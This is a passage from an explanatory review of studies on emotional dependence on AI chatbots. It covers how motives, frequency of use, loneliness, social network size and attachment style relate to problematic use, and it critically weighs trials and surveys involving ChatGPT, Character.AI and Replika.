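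People who had used chatbots most intensively at the start were also less likely to return for the follow-up, as were those with higher well-being. Almost all of the loss seems to have come from people leaving Prolific, the website used to recruit them, which people do for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results accordingly, but it can only use what the first survey recorded. If some heavy users dropped out because their lives got much worse after that survey, the correction could not account for it.

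### How much people use it, or what for

Two people can use ChatGPT equally often, with only one becoming emotionally dependent on it. If such cases are common, why someone uses a chatbot should be a better warning sign than how much they use it.

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, tested this on 114 adults who had taken part in an earlier experiment. In August 2024, participants had rated four motives for using AI: escaping stress or problems, company, entertainment, and practical purposes such as finding information. A year later, they answered questions about problematic use, how often they used AI and what they used it for. Two of the questions about purpose covered emotional uses, overcoming difficulties and managing feelings.

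In a model by Suh and colleagues, nine personal characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in problematic use. The characteristics were age, gender, race, education, household size, mental health, earlier AI use, loneliness and impulsivity, and only age was a clear predictor. Suh and colleagues call the result inconclusive because 114 people are too few to detect small effects of nine characteristics at once, so loneliness and mental health may still matter.

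Motives predicted problematic use better than frequency of use did. A model with people's overall level of motivation from the year before, plus age, education and mental health, explained about 39% of the variation. Frequency of use explained 28%, even though it had the advantage of being measured in the same survey as the outcome. About half of the participants reported no escape motive in 2024, and slightly fewer reported no social motive. Those who reported either motive scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later.

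All four motives predicted later problematic use, and Suh and colleagues could not separate the motives' effects when they put them in the same model. Even people who were very keen on AI for a practical purpose, such as learning Spanish, tended to have somewhat higher problematic use scores a year later.

To find out why, the researchers measured how much of each association disappeared after accounting for how people were now using AI. For the social motive, emotional use accounted for 77% of the association and frequency for 22%. For the practical motive, the figures were 94% and 39%. These percentages come from separate models, so they can add up to more than 100%. When the researchers put all the explanations in a single model, emotional use remained the largest by far, frequency kept a small role, and practical use no longer played a role.

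Suh and colleagues take this to mean that the risk lies in a drift towards emotional use, which can happen to people who started using AI for something else. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found on Character.AI. But Suh and colleagues asked only at the end of the study what people used AI for, so they can't tell whether people began discussing their worries with it during the study or had been doing so all along.

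The questionnaires also overlap, because Suh and colleagues seem to have kept the problematic-use statement about relieving helplessness or anxiety. That statement is only one item of ten, so it cannot produce the whole correlation of 0.69 between emotional use and problematic use, but it must inflate the correlation somewhat.

The comparison also slightly disadvantages frequency, because the study measured it roughly. It recorded how often each person used their main AI product, on a scale from "never" to "multiple times per day". Nora and Piet would both be at the top of that scale, along with someone who asks for two recipes a day and someone who talks to a chatbot for five hours. Rough measures tend to show weaker associations than precise ones, so recording minutes of use might have shown a stronger association.

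The results may not hold for people with problematic use, because most people in the study had no problem. The average score for problematic use was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint. The final sample was also probably at lower risk than the original one. The people who had dropped out since the earlier experiment were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed.

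Suh and colleagues also did not measure problematic use in 2024, so some of the seven may already have had the problem. If so, their motives accompanied the problem rather than predicting its development. The survey also left out the scale's statements about anxiety without access and failed attempts to cut down, because another of its questionnaires covered similar topics. That makes sense for the study's purposes, but anxiety without access is the closer of the two to emotional dependence.

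Even so, what people use a chatbot for is probably a better guide than how much they use it. In the ChatGPT records, most of the heaviest voice users rarely said anything that suggested emotional involvement. The Character.AI study gives this view less support. Intensity, companionship and self-disclosure all had about the same weak association with well-being, and intensity was the best predictor of who would continue. Knowing that someone wants company may add little on an app that so many people already use for company.

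How often people use chatbots still matters to some extent. In Suh and colleagues' study, among people with similar motives, those who used AI more often reported more problematic use. Among people who used it equally often, those with stronger motives did. Someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort once a month is unlikely to come to depend on it, but someone who does so every night might.

### People who did not choose a chatbot

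The best way to find out whether using a chatbot creates dependence is to give one to people who did not ask for it. The participants in Suh and colleagues' study had already taken part in such an experiment, run by Chandra and colleagues in the summer of 2024. For five weeks, 89 people used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day in a social or emotional way, such as talking through personal struggles or managing stress. Another 60 used AI and the internet as usual.

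The first group, who were deliberately using chatbots for the sort of conversation that worries researchers most, became more attached to them and came to see them as more empathetic, but their dependence did not measurably increase. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, the group also said they liked spending time with other people, and more so as the weeks went on.

A year later, Suh and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two groups in dependence, problematic use, motives or sense of connection to others. The first group was slightly lonelier, but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. These results are somewhat reassuring, but with only 114 people left, even a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which would matter if real, could fail to reach significance.

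Guingrich and Graziano used a companion chatbot, which should be a tougher test. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play *New York Times* word games (Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword) for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof and earned bonuses for taking part on most days. Both groups averaged 6.6 days a week, and 155 people completed the study.

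The Replika users and the game players ended up with similar levels of loneliness and social health, a measure of how content people are with their relationships and social lives. After one week and after two, the Replika users reported wanting company and support more than the players did, but this difference had gone by the end. It is unclear why it appeared. Replika might have made company more appealing, or made people feel the lack of it.

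Guingrich and Graziano also checked whether vulnerable people were affected more. They used the first day's answers about mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health to sort the Replika users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47. The more vulnerable group reported no greater effect on their relationships or social interactions. These groups are small, and the users were asked whether they thought Replika had changed their social lives, so the result is weak evidence about who would come to depend on it.

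Four weeks after the payments stopped, the researchers asked participants whether they had continued, and 65 people in each group replied. In the Replika group, 14 (22%) had kept using the app, but most of them quit within two weeks, and six were still using it at the time of the survey. In the word-game group, 40 (62%) had kept playing, and 26 were still playing when surveyed.

Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it turned out to be much less so. This is good evidence against the idea that companion chatbots hook almost anyone who tries them, but much weaker evidence about emotional dependence. A person can do the crossword every morning for decades without depending on it emotionally. The follow-up recorded whether people had continued and for how long, so the six remaining Replika users may have been casually curious, or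 one of them may have come to need it badly.

A trial of this size would probably miss a rare outcome. If one new user in 100 became dependent on Replika, a sample of 65 would have a better than even chance of including no such person. The researchers had also asked participants, for their own security, not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive. Confiding in a chatbot is one of the main ways people grow close to it, so participants may have had a less intimate experience than Replika's devoted users do.

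The people in these experiments also differ from those who seek out a companion. Guingrich and Graziano describe two earlier studies that show the contrast. In one, researchers asked 118 people to have seven short conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and the participants liked it less and told it less as time went on. In the other, researchers interviewed 28 people over 12 weeks who had recently started using Replika before the study, and they described relationships that had deepened gradually, much as friendships do. The comparison is rough because Replika and Mitsuku are different products, but it suggests that whether a person's interest grows or fades over a few weeks depends partly on what they wanted in the first place.

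### Whether heavy use causes dependence or expresses it

In the experiments, using a chatbot for ten minutes a day for three to five weeks produced less dependence than we would expect if time with a chatbot were enough to cause it, even when the conversations were emotional or the chatbot was designed as a companion. But ten minutes a day is not heavy use. No researcher has assigned people to spend three hours a night with a companion for a year, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it. The experiments therefore rule out a strong effect of light use on most people, but leave open what heavy use does to the few who adopt it.

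The opposite view is that heavy use is merely a symptom of a strong need for comfort, and that these people would have relied on something else if chatbots had not existed. This would explain why people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and why motives predicted problematic use a year later. It explains the Character.AI results less well, because intensive users moved towards companionship and self-disclosure whether or not they had started there. A defender could reply that these users had a need from the beginning that the first survey missed, since six questions about well-being could easily fail to detect a problem such as a marriage about to end.

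It seems more likely that both accounts are partly right. Piet began writing to ChatGPT because difficult phone calls frightened him. It calmed him down, so he wrote sooner the next time, and after a while he no longer needed to ring his sister to feel better. He now has one fewer person to turn to, which gives him more reason to write. He needed comfort before he started using the chatbot, but using it has made comfort harder to find elsewhere. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries found signs of a similar loop between loneliness and chatbot use. Judging by the Character.AI figures, each turn of the loop probably has a very small effect on the average user.

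Both Zhang and colleagues and Suh and colleagues call for more frequent surveys. With three or more rounds, researchers could see whether people's use rises before or after their dependence does. Suh and colleagues also want studies to recruit people who already have trouble controlling their use, who barely appear in the existing samples.

Researchers could learn more from an experiment that reduces chatbot use. They could recruit several hundred people who already use a chatbot heavily for comfort, ask a random half to cut down for two months, and offer both halves the same human support. If those who cut down needed the chatbot less at the end than those who carried on, their use had been helping to sustain the dependence. If they needed it just as much and went straight back to it, their use was probably more a symptom of the dependence than a cause. For now, the most plausible reading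 is that need leads most of these people to heavy use, which then makes it harder for some of them to stop.

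## Loneliness and small social networks

Lonely people seem likely to become emotionally dependent on chatbots. The usual explanation is that a chatbot brings relief, so the person turns to it more and to other people less, and ends up lonelier, with more reason to go back. An evening with a chatbot is also easier than an evening with people, who may be busy or say no.

Researchers who worry about this loop tend to compare chatbots to snacks. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn says that chips are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but they shouldn't replace better food. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) uses the phrase "social snack". The comparison works only if the relief is real but brief, if lonely people respond by using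 chatbots more, and if that use then harms their human relationships. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, though mostly by measuring loneliness or well-being rather than dependence.

### How long the relief lasts

Many users say that companion chatbots make them less lonely. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp et al., 2024) found that 19.5% of Replika's app reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and that the Replika reviews that mentioned it gave higher ratings. But users whom Replika made lonelier may have deleted it without writing a review, so the researchers also ran experiments.

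In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people recruited online spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness before and after. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among those who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a person. It fell by about three points among those who watched YouTube, which could have been chance, and rose among those who did nothing. The researchers conclude that the chatbot worked about as well as a person. But the two conversation groups had only 54 and 46 people, too few to rule out a sizeable difference, and the experiment compared the chatbot with a stranger who was also paid to take part, not with a friend.

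In a longer experiment, one group was asked to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. Among the 314 people who finished the chatbot version, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. The improvement was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, but it happened every day, so it wasn't just due to the novelty of the first conversation.

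The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next session. The control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the second, third and fifth days, so people about to talk to the chatbot were roughly as lonely as people without one. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups over the week, perhaps because a daily check-in feels caring, as De Freitas and colleagues suggest. The experiment ended on the seventh day, so it can't show the effects of months of use. A marketing professor quoted by Schoenberger called the result evidence of "momentary relief", which seems right. Brief relief also fits the loop, since relief that lasted a month would give people less reason to come back every evening.

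Much of the relief seems to come from feeling heard. In another experiment, with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same language model three sets of instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with a formal assistant, but did not fall with a bot that could only help with arithmetic, units and grammar. Participants felt far more heard by the companion (70.6 out of 100) than by the assistant (24.9). Nora, who asks ChatGPT about her phrasing, would probably get little of this relief no matter how often she used it.

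Results from longer studies are mixed on whether the benefit builds up. The Association for Psychological Science describes a trial that randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot was no better than the journal. De Freitas notes that the paired students had already met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, so the comparison may have been slightly biased against the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano's three-week Replika trial found no advantage in reducing loneliness either.

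PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* reports a controlled study in which Replika users were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months, even though the comparison group had access to counselling and mental health events. This is the best evidence so far that the relief can last, but at least two other studies found no such benefit. The evidence for immediate relief is much stronger.

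Most of the people in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments were not very lonely to begin with, averaging about a third of the way up the loneliness scale. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, who are most likely to get stuck in the loop.

### A year of surveys in four countries

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) examined whether people who turn to chatbots become lonelier over several months. They surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih puts the exact number at 2,149, of whom 979 answered all four surveys. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months. Social use included regular conversations, companionship and advice on life decisions, so someone who asked ChatGPT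 whether to change jobs would count. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others over those four months, and with a broader measure of how socially connected they felt. With either measure, people who felt lonelier in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next one, which supports the first half of the loop.

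People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later, but their broader sense of connection did not fall significantly.

Dunn's explanation is that feelings of isolation change faster than a sense of connection. Suppose Piet spends the spring writing to ChatGPT instead of ringing his sister. By summer he might well say that he has felt isolated lately, while still thinking of himself as someone with a sister and a few old friends. That sense of connection took years to form, and a few months of chatbot use would barely change it. It could still predict how much he uses a chatbot, because chatbot use can change from day to day.

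The link with isolation could also be a fluke or have some other cause. An answer to a single question depends more on a person's mood that day than a score from a longer questionnaire does. The significant result for isolation and the non-significant one for connection also don't show that chatbots affect only isolation, because the two underlying effects could be about the same size. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They asked about events such as moving house or breaking up with a partner, and people who had been through one did not go on to use chatbots more. But gradually becoming depressed, for example, could raise someone's chatbot use in one survey and their isolation in the next.

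Average social use also stayed about the same all year. If the loop were strong and common, average use should have risen as lonely people used chatbots more, became lonelier and then used them even more. A few people may have spiraled while others lost interest, but most social users were probably not in such a loop. Folk and Dunn's results are better evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely.

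### Having few people to confide in

How lonely someone feels often doesn't match the size of their social network. A widower with one close friend may want nobody else, while a student with nine people to confide in can be lonely after moving to a new city. The student is more at risk if people become dependent on chatbots because they feel lonely, but the widower is more at risk if they become dependent because they have hardly anyone else to call.

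The team that followed Character.AI users for a year also studied network size in a one-off survey. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) asked 1,131 adult users how many relatives and how many friends they felt at ease with and could talk to about private matters. The two studies recruited people in the same way and their samples may well overlap, so they are not fully independent evidence.

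In the one-off survey, 11.8% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. People were about three percentage points more likely to give this reason for each standard deviation decrease in the size of their social network. Those with smaller networks were also more willing to disclose things about themselves, but they didn't use chatbots more intensively. Single people were slightly less likely than those in relationships to use chatbots mainly for companionship, which is surprising if chatbots mostly fill a gap in people's lives.

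People who used chatbots mainly for company scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than others who used them equally intensively. The gap was wider among heavier users and those who disclosed more, so companionship seekers in these groups seem to fare worst. But the evidence is fairly limited, because only about 133 people named companionship as their main reason. When Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions of their chatbots, the gap did not vary significantly with intensity or disclosure.

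Low well-being could easily be the cause of heavy disclosure, since people in distress have more to disclose. Of the donated chats in which participants disclosed most, 60.8% were about emotional distress and 18.0% touched on suicidal thoughts. Three of the six well-being questions also concerned loneliness, social support and belonging, so a low score partly means that people who came for company lacked it.

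In the study, companionship use was no more closely tied to low well-being among people with few confidants than among people with many, and two further tests gave evidence against a meaningful difference. The paper therefore doesn't support the warning in Stanford HAI's summary, which singles out people with small networks and says that intense use went with poor well-being among them.

Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues' coefficients imply that this association was stronger for people with small networks (about 0.36 at one standard deviation below the average network size, compared with 0.14 at one standard deviation above). The researchers instead describe this pattern as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of having friends. We can't tell from a survey taken at one time which description is closer to the truth.

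Chatbot use also appears to explain very little of why people with few confidants are unhappier. Someone one standard deviation below the average in network size scored about half a point lower on well-being and was three percentage points more likely to use chatbots mainly for company. Even if chatbots caused the whole 0.48-point gap, that three-point difference would account for only about 0.014 of a point. The team's follow-up study similarly found that less in-person time with people linked chatbot use to well-being only very weakly.

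### When people have someone else to turn to

How much help people can count on may matter more than how many people they know. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart, and 1,200 answered every time. The students rated how much support they felt they got from chatbots and, in the first survey, how much they could get from family, friends and other people close to them.

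Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey tended to be less lonely in the third, but only if they had started out with strong human support. The association was not significant for students with little human support, so chatbots may do less to relieve loneliness in the people who most need help.

Hu suggests that well-supported students may use a chatbot to sort out their feelings or to prepare to ask someone for help. A student with nobody to ask can still prepare, but won't get to have the conversation. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Dunn that makes Hu's suggestion more plausible. People who practised a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to go on to have it than people who used AI for something unrelated.

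Hu also found that students who felt more supported by chatbots tended to report more anxiety about social situations in the next survey, and that students with more of this anxiety tended to be lonelier in the survey after that. Feeling supported by a chatbot may therefore make students lonelier by increasing their social anxiety, even if it also makes them less lonely in another way. The study didn't measure whether students saw less of other people, so it can't show that chatbots were replacing human contact. The results are also less certain than they look, because Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of which students were classmates. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so 1,200 of them provide less information than 1,200 unrelated people.

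By contrast, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a one-time survey in Guangzhou, found that older adults who used chatbots for companionship were less lonely than non-users. The difference was largest among those with the weakest human ties. Hu's study has the advantage of following people over time, but it covered only a few months and its participants were students, who regularly meet new people. Its findings may not apply to older people who rarely leave the house.

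### Loneliness and dependence itself

Most of these studies don't show whether anyone became dependent. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* (Liu, Shih and colleagues, 2026) did measure dependence, in a survey of 666 adults recruited through Chinese online communities for companion app users.

The study's explanation has two steps. People who see a chatbot as humanlike tend to feel accepted, capable and free to express themselves when they use it, and people who feel this way tend to score higher on dependence. The second step was stronger for lonelier users, with a standardized coefficient of about 0.41, compared with about 0.23 for less lonely users. Feeling accepted by a chatbot probably matters more to someone who rarely feels accepted by anybody else, which could explain the difference.

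The result is fragile. It was not significant among the 583 people who used one of the five companion apps named in the survey, but was much stronger among the 83 who mostly used something else. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it needs replication. Their dependence questionnaire also includes a statement about feeling that the chatbot really understands you, which closely resembles two statements they used to measure how human it seems. This overlap makes the whole chain look stronger than it is, though it doesn't explain the role of loneliness.

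Loneliness by itself was only weakly correlated with dependence (r = 0.19) and could account for about 4% of the differences in it. The link disappeared once Liu and colleagues controlled for how human the chatbot seemed and how well it met people's needs, though loneliness may increase dependence partly through those two factors. Similarly, *Behaviour authors emotion* reports that loneliness did not predict emotional closeness with AI among 301 adults in the United States.

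This may partly reflect whom researchers survey. If most people in a companion-app community were already lonely when they joined, loneliness would be a weak predictor of which members became dependent. It might still be a good predictor of who joins.

Liu and colleagues also cite a large survey of Japanese adults in which using an AI companion was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among people who were very lonely. This is consistent with lonely users being at greater risk, because a person can feel better because of a chatbot and also be dependent on it. If lonely people gain the most from a chatbot, they also have the most to lose when it is unavailable. Piet, for example, has better evenings when he writes to ChatGPT, which is why he becomes very distressed during an outage.

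The Japanese result may also partly reflect who keeps using these products, since lonely people who got nothing from an AI companion would mostly have stopped using it and no longer count as users.

### Different kinds of lonely user

Averages like these can hide large differences between users, so some researchers sort users into types. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) lists several such attempts, including one by another team led by a researcher named Liu. That team grouped users of companion chatbots by their loneliness, their pattern of use and how problematic it was, and found seven types. Two, "Lonely Light" and "Lonely Moderate", combined loneliness with fairly limited use. Another was called "Socially Challenged Frequent", and the type named for its dependence was "Fulfilled Dependent". If the labels are accurate, many lonely users don't use companion chatbots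 heavily, and some dependent users get something they value from them.

Sahandi and Banks studied 467 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom who used AI socially, about three quarters of them through a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. They found five types of user, distinguished mainly by how close and rewarding the relationship felt. The type with the closest bonds was the least lonely, averaging 2.6 on a seven-point scale. The most detached type, who felt no overlap between themselves and the AI, was the loneliest, at 4.1. The closest type made up only 6.5% of the sample, or about 30 people, so its average is imprecise.

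User type explained 34% of the variation in the closeness and care people felt from the AI, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks take this to mean that AI can meet an immediate need for connection without resolving the wider problem. That may be true, but there are at least two other possible explanations for the closest users' low loneliness. The AI may have made them less lonely, or they may be warm people who get close to friends and chatbots alike. The study also didn't measure dependence, and the bond may have been harmless for some of those 30 people.

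Treating lonely users as a single high-risk group would therefore be a mistake. A company that screened its users for loneliness would flag many people who open the app once a week and don't think about it in between. It could also miss someone who knows many people but can only calm down after an argument by writing to a chatbot.

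## Attachment style and seeing the chatbot as a person

Attachment theory is one attempt to explain why some people need so much reassurance, even when they have plenty of friends. The British psychoanalyst John Bowlby developed it to describe the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. According to the University of Illinois' *Adult Attachment Theory and Research*, researchers assume that the same motivational system produces the bonds between parent and child and between adult partners.

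People want to stay close to an attachment figure and become distressed when separated for long. They go to this person for comfort when upset, which psychologists call using the person as a safe haven. They also use the person as a secure base, exploring more confidently because they know someone is there for them. A toddler does this when she glances back at her father before walking over to some other children. An adult might do it by applying for a risky job because he knows his wife will support him if it goes badly.

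Psychologists call people secure if they are low in both attachment anxiety and attachment avoidance. The two dimensions are separate, so a person can also be high in both, wanting comfort badly but pulling away when others offer it.

A chatbot might suit people with an anxious attachment style. If a woman high in attachment anxiety messages her boyfriend after a bad day and he doesn't reply for three hours, she may spend those hours wondering whether he is losing interest. ChatGPT would answer within seconds, and just as patiently if she raised the same worry for the fifth time. After a few such evenings, she might well turn to it first.

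Attachment theory supports two opposite predictions about avoidant people. They dislike relying on anyone, so they might not want to rely on a chatbot. But if what they dislike is being vulnerable in front of another person, a chatbot could be ideal, because they can talk about their feelings without anyone judging them or expecting anything back. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* cites studies in which both anxious and avoidant people were more likely to engage emotionally with AI.

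### Anxious and avoidant users of ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence comes from *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of 168 people aged 18 to 25 who had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks. Participants answered a standard questionnaire about romantic relationships and another about their experiences with ChatGPT. The researchers also analysed 19,930 messages from the 105 participants whose conversation histories were long enough and mostly in English.

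Anxious participants were more emotionally engaged with ChatGPT (r = 0.40), meaning that they agreed more with statements about finding it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, feeling relief afterwards and feeling understood. The link remained after Wang and colleagues controlled for age, gender and frequency of use (β = 0.43), while avoidance was not related to engagement (β = 0.01). Anxious participants also trusted ChatGPT's information more (β = 0.27), and avoidant ones trusted it less (β = −0.15). Wang and colleagues call these coefficients standardized, but judging by the paper's other statistics, they appear to be in points on the original scales. Neither anxiety nor avoidance was related to how many messages people sent.

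Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that anxious people showed "increased dependence", but their results don't show this. Only one statement in the questionnaire was about dependence. It described worrying about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks, and attachment anxiety did not significantly predict people's answers. The statement also concerns practical reliance like Nora's, and Piet could be emotionally dependent without worrying about it. The study is good evidence that anxious people get more comfort from ChatGPT, which might be a step towards dependence.

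The messages support this to some extent. Anxious participants used more emotional words (r = 0.31) and more words such as "I" and "me" (r = 0.28). But the researchers excluded messages of 20 or more words to filter out pasted homework and code, which would also have excluded a long account of a break-up.

They then read 100 messages from ten of the most anxious participants and 100 from ten of the most avoidant. Most messages in both groups were about homework or technical problems. Thirteen of the anxious group's messages were personal expression, including one from someone who missed an ex and couldn't sleep. Seven of the avoidant group's were, and some of those only asked things like what the user would look like as a cartoon character. Each person contributed ten messages, so one student writing about a breakup could account for most of the difference.

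For avoidant people, an average near zero could hide some who ignore the chatbot and others who use it to keep people at a distance. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (Lin and Hou, 2026) reports examples of the second pattern from interviews with seven undergraduates who were in relationships and used ChatGPT regularly. The securely attached students used ChatGPT to sort out their thoughts and did not want to replace conversations with their partners. Avoidant students turned to it when their emotions were strongest, and one said it might be a "crutch" for avoiding vulnerability with another person.

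That student may be at some risk of dependence, because someone who takes every difficult feeling to ChatGPT gets less practice sharing those feelings with a partner. But the seven students chose their own attachment styles after a short explanation, and none chose the anxious style. The interviews show that avoidant people can use a chatbot this way, but not how many do or whether they come to need it.

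*Will users fall in love with ChatGPT?* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2025) studied emotional dependence more directly. It surveyed 466 people who had already had emotional interactions with ChatGPT and concluded that anxiously attached users were "predisposed" to depend on ChatGPT, which suggests the anxiety came first. This is plausible because attachment styles are fairly stable, but they can change with new relationships, especially in young adulthood. A survey of existing users can't rule out that months of instant replies made some of them less patient with people.

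Even if attachment anxiety raises the risk, most anxiously attached people will not become dependent. Wang and colleagues put the share of adults who are anxiously attached at about 20%. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to the chatbot. Even if all of those users were anxiously attached, they would make up less than 1% of ChatGPT's anxiously attached users, assuming anxious attachment is as common among its users as among other adults.

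### When an anxious person sees the chatbot as human

People with attachment anxiety probably get little reassurance from a chatbot they see as a mere tool. If so, attachment anxiety should matter more among people who readily see AI as human. In *Attachment Anxiety and Problematic Use of Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Heng and Zhang (2025) tested this by surveying 504 adults in China (average age about 22) on attachment anxiety, anthropomorphism (with statements such as "I think AI is alive"), emotional attachment to AI and problematic use.

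People who were more anxious reported more problematic use (r = 0.48), and so did people who saw AI as more human (r = 0.68). The link between anxiety and problematic use was also stronger among people who saw AI as more human.

This example uses invented people and rounded coefficients from Heng and Zhang, in points on five-point scales. Someone with average anxiety and anthropomorphism scores about 2.1 for problematic use. Each point of anxiety above average adds 0.26, and each point of anthropomorphism adds 0.53. The interaction adds 0.16 times the product of the two differences from average. A person one point above average in both traits therefore scores 2.1 + 0.26 + 0.53 + 0.16 = 3.05. If one trait is a point above average and the other a point below, the product is negative, so the interaction subtracts 0.16.

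| Illustrative scores for problematic use | Anthropomorphism one point below average | Anthropomorphism one point above average |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety one point below average | 1.47 | 2.21 |
| Anxiety one point above average | 1.67 | 3.05 |

An anxious person scores 0.84 higher than a calm one when both see AI as human, but only 0.20 higher when neither does. Anthropomorphism also matters more than anxiety in the table, since a calm person who sees AI as human scores higher than an anxious person who doesn't.

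Heng and Zhang themselves report a starker contrast. Each additional point of anxiety raises problematic use by almost nothing (0.006) among people low in anthropomorphism and by 0.171 among people high in it. But these figures appear to leave out any effect that runs through emotional attachment to AI. If anxious people develop problems because they become attached, that effect is part of their susceptibility and should be included. The overall effects implied by the model are about 0.10 for the low group and 0.42 for the high group. Anxiety still matters much more for people who see AI as human, but it probably matters a little for the others too.

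The interaction may be partly due to the scale. The lowest possible score is 1, and people who don't see AI as human already score close to that, so the less anxious among them can't score much lower than the more anxious. A scale that distinguished better between people with few problems might show a smaller interaction.

Emotional attachment and problematic use are also hard to tell apart in this study. Their correlation was 0.80, so they share about 64% of their variation, and two questionnaires about the same thing could easily produce a correlation that high. Heng and Zhang's explanation, that anxiety leads to attachment, which leads to problematic use, works only if attachment and problematic use are distinct. Dagnino and colleagues found a similar confusion in five of the eight studies they reviewed on psychological and emotional dependence.

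The order of events is also uncertain. Someone who has talked to a character every night for a year may come to see it as more alive, so anthropomorphism could result from heavy use. Yan describes the study's findings as a group of related variables, "not a demonstrated developmental sequence". Still, the general pattern makes sense and resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that feeling accepted by a humanlike chatbot was more strongly associated with dependence in lonelier users.

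### Traits and trust in the OpenAI and MIT trial

The four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab measured participants' traits at the start and their dependence at the end. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported an exploratory analysis of which characteristics and perceptions were associated with worse outcomes.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial (β = 0.13). Those with higher scores on an attachment questionnaire were lonelier at the end (β = 0.11) but not significantly more dependent (β = 0.04). The paper's abstract reports both findings in one sentence, and only the word "respectively" shows which trait goes with which outcome. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the trial linked attachment to dependence.

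This result is more compatible with the studies of anxious attachment than it seems. The trial combined its attachment questions into a single score for what Fang and colleagues describe as a tendency towards attachment to others, which is different from fearing rejection. The analysis would also miss anyone whose anxiety had made them dependent before the first measurement, a week into the trial. Finally, it controlled for trust. If anxious people trust ChatGPT more, as Wang and colleagues found, and trust leads to dependence, controlling for trust hides part of the effect of anxiety.

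The estimates are also imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.04 for both trust and attachment. The true coefficient for attachment could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.12, so the trial gives no clear evidence that attachment scores predict dependence, but it can't rule out a modest link.

It found no link between dependence and neuroticism (β = −0.02), a tendency towards worry and unstable moods. By contrast, *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* (Petrova, 2025) reports on a survey of 103 Chinese users of companion apps such as Doubao and Xingye, in which the more neurotic users felt more intimacy with the AI. One of them said in an interview that the companion was always there, whatever their mood.

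The two results could both be right. The Chinese survey's measure of intimacy combined trust, attachment, self-disclosure, rapport and addiction, so someone could score high by confiding in an app without needing it. People who were curious and open to new experiences also scored higher, and they seemed to enjoy the conversations as a kind of play. The trial measured dependence specifically, mostly among people who had never used a companion chatbot, and separated neuroticism from dozens of other characteristics.

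Neuroticism also complicates the findings on attachment anxiety, because someone who worries about everything will probably worry about being abandoned too. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Heng and Zhang controlled for neuroticism, so some of what they attribute to attachment may be due to a general tendency to worry.

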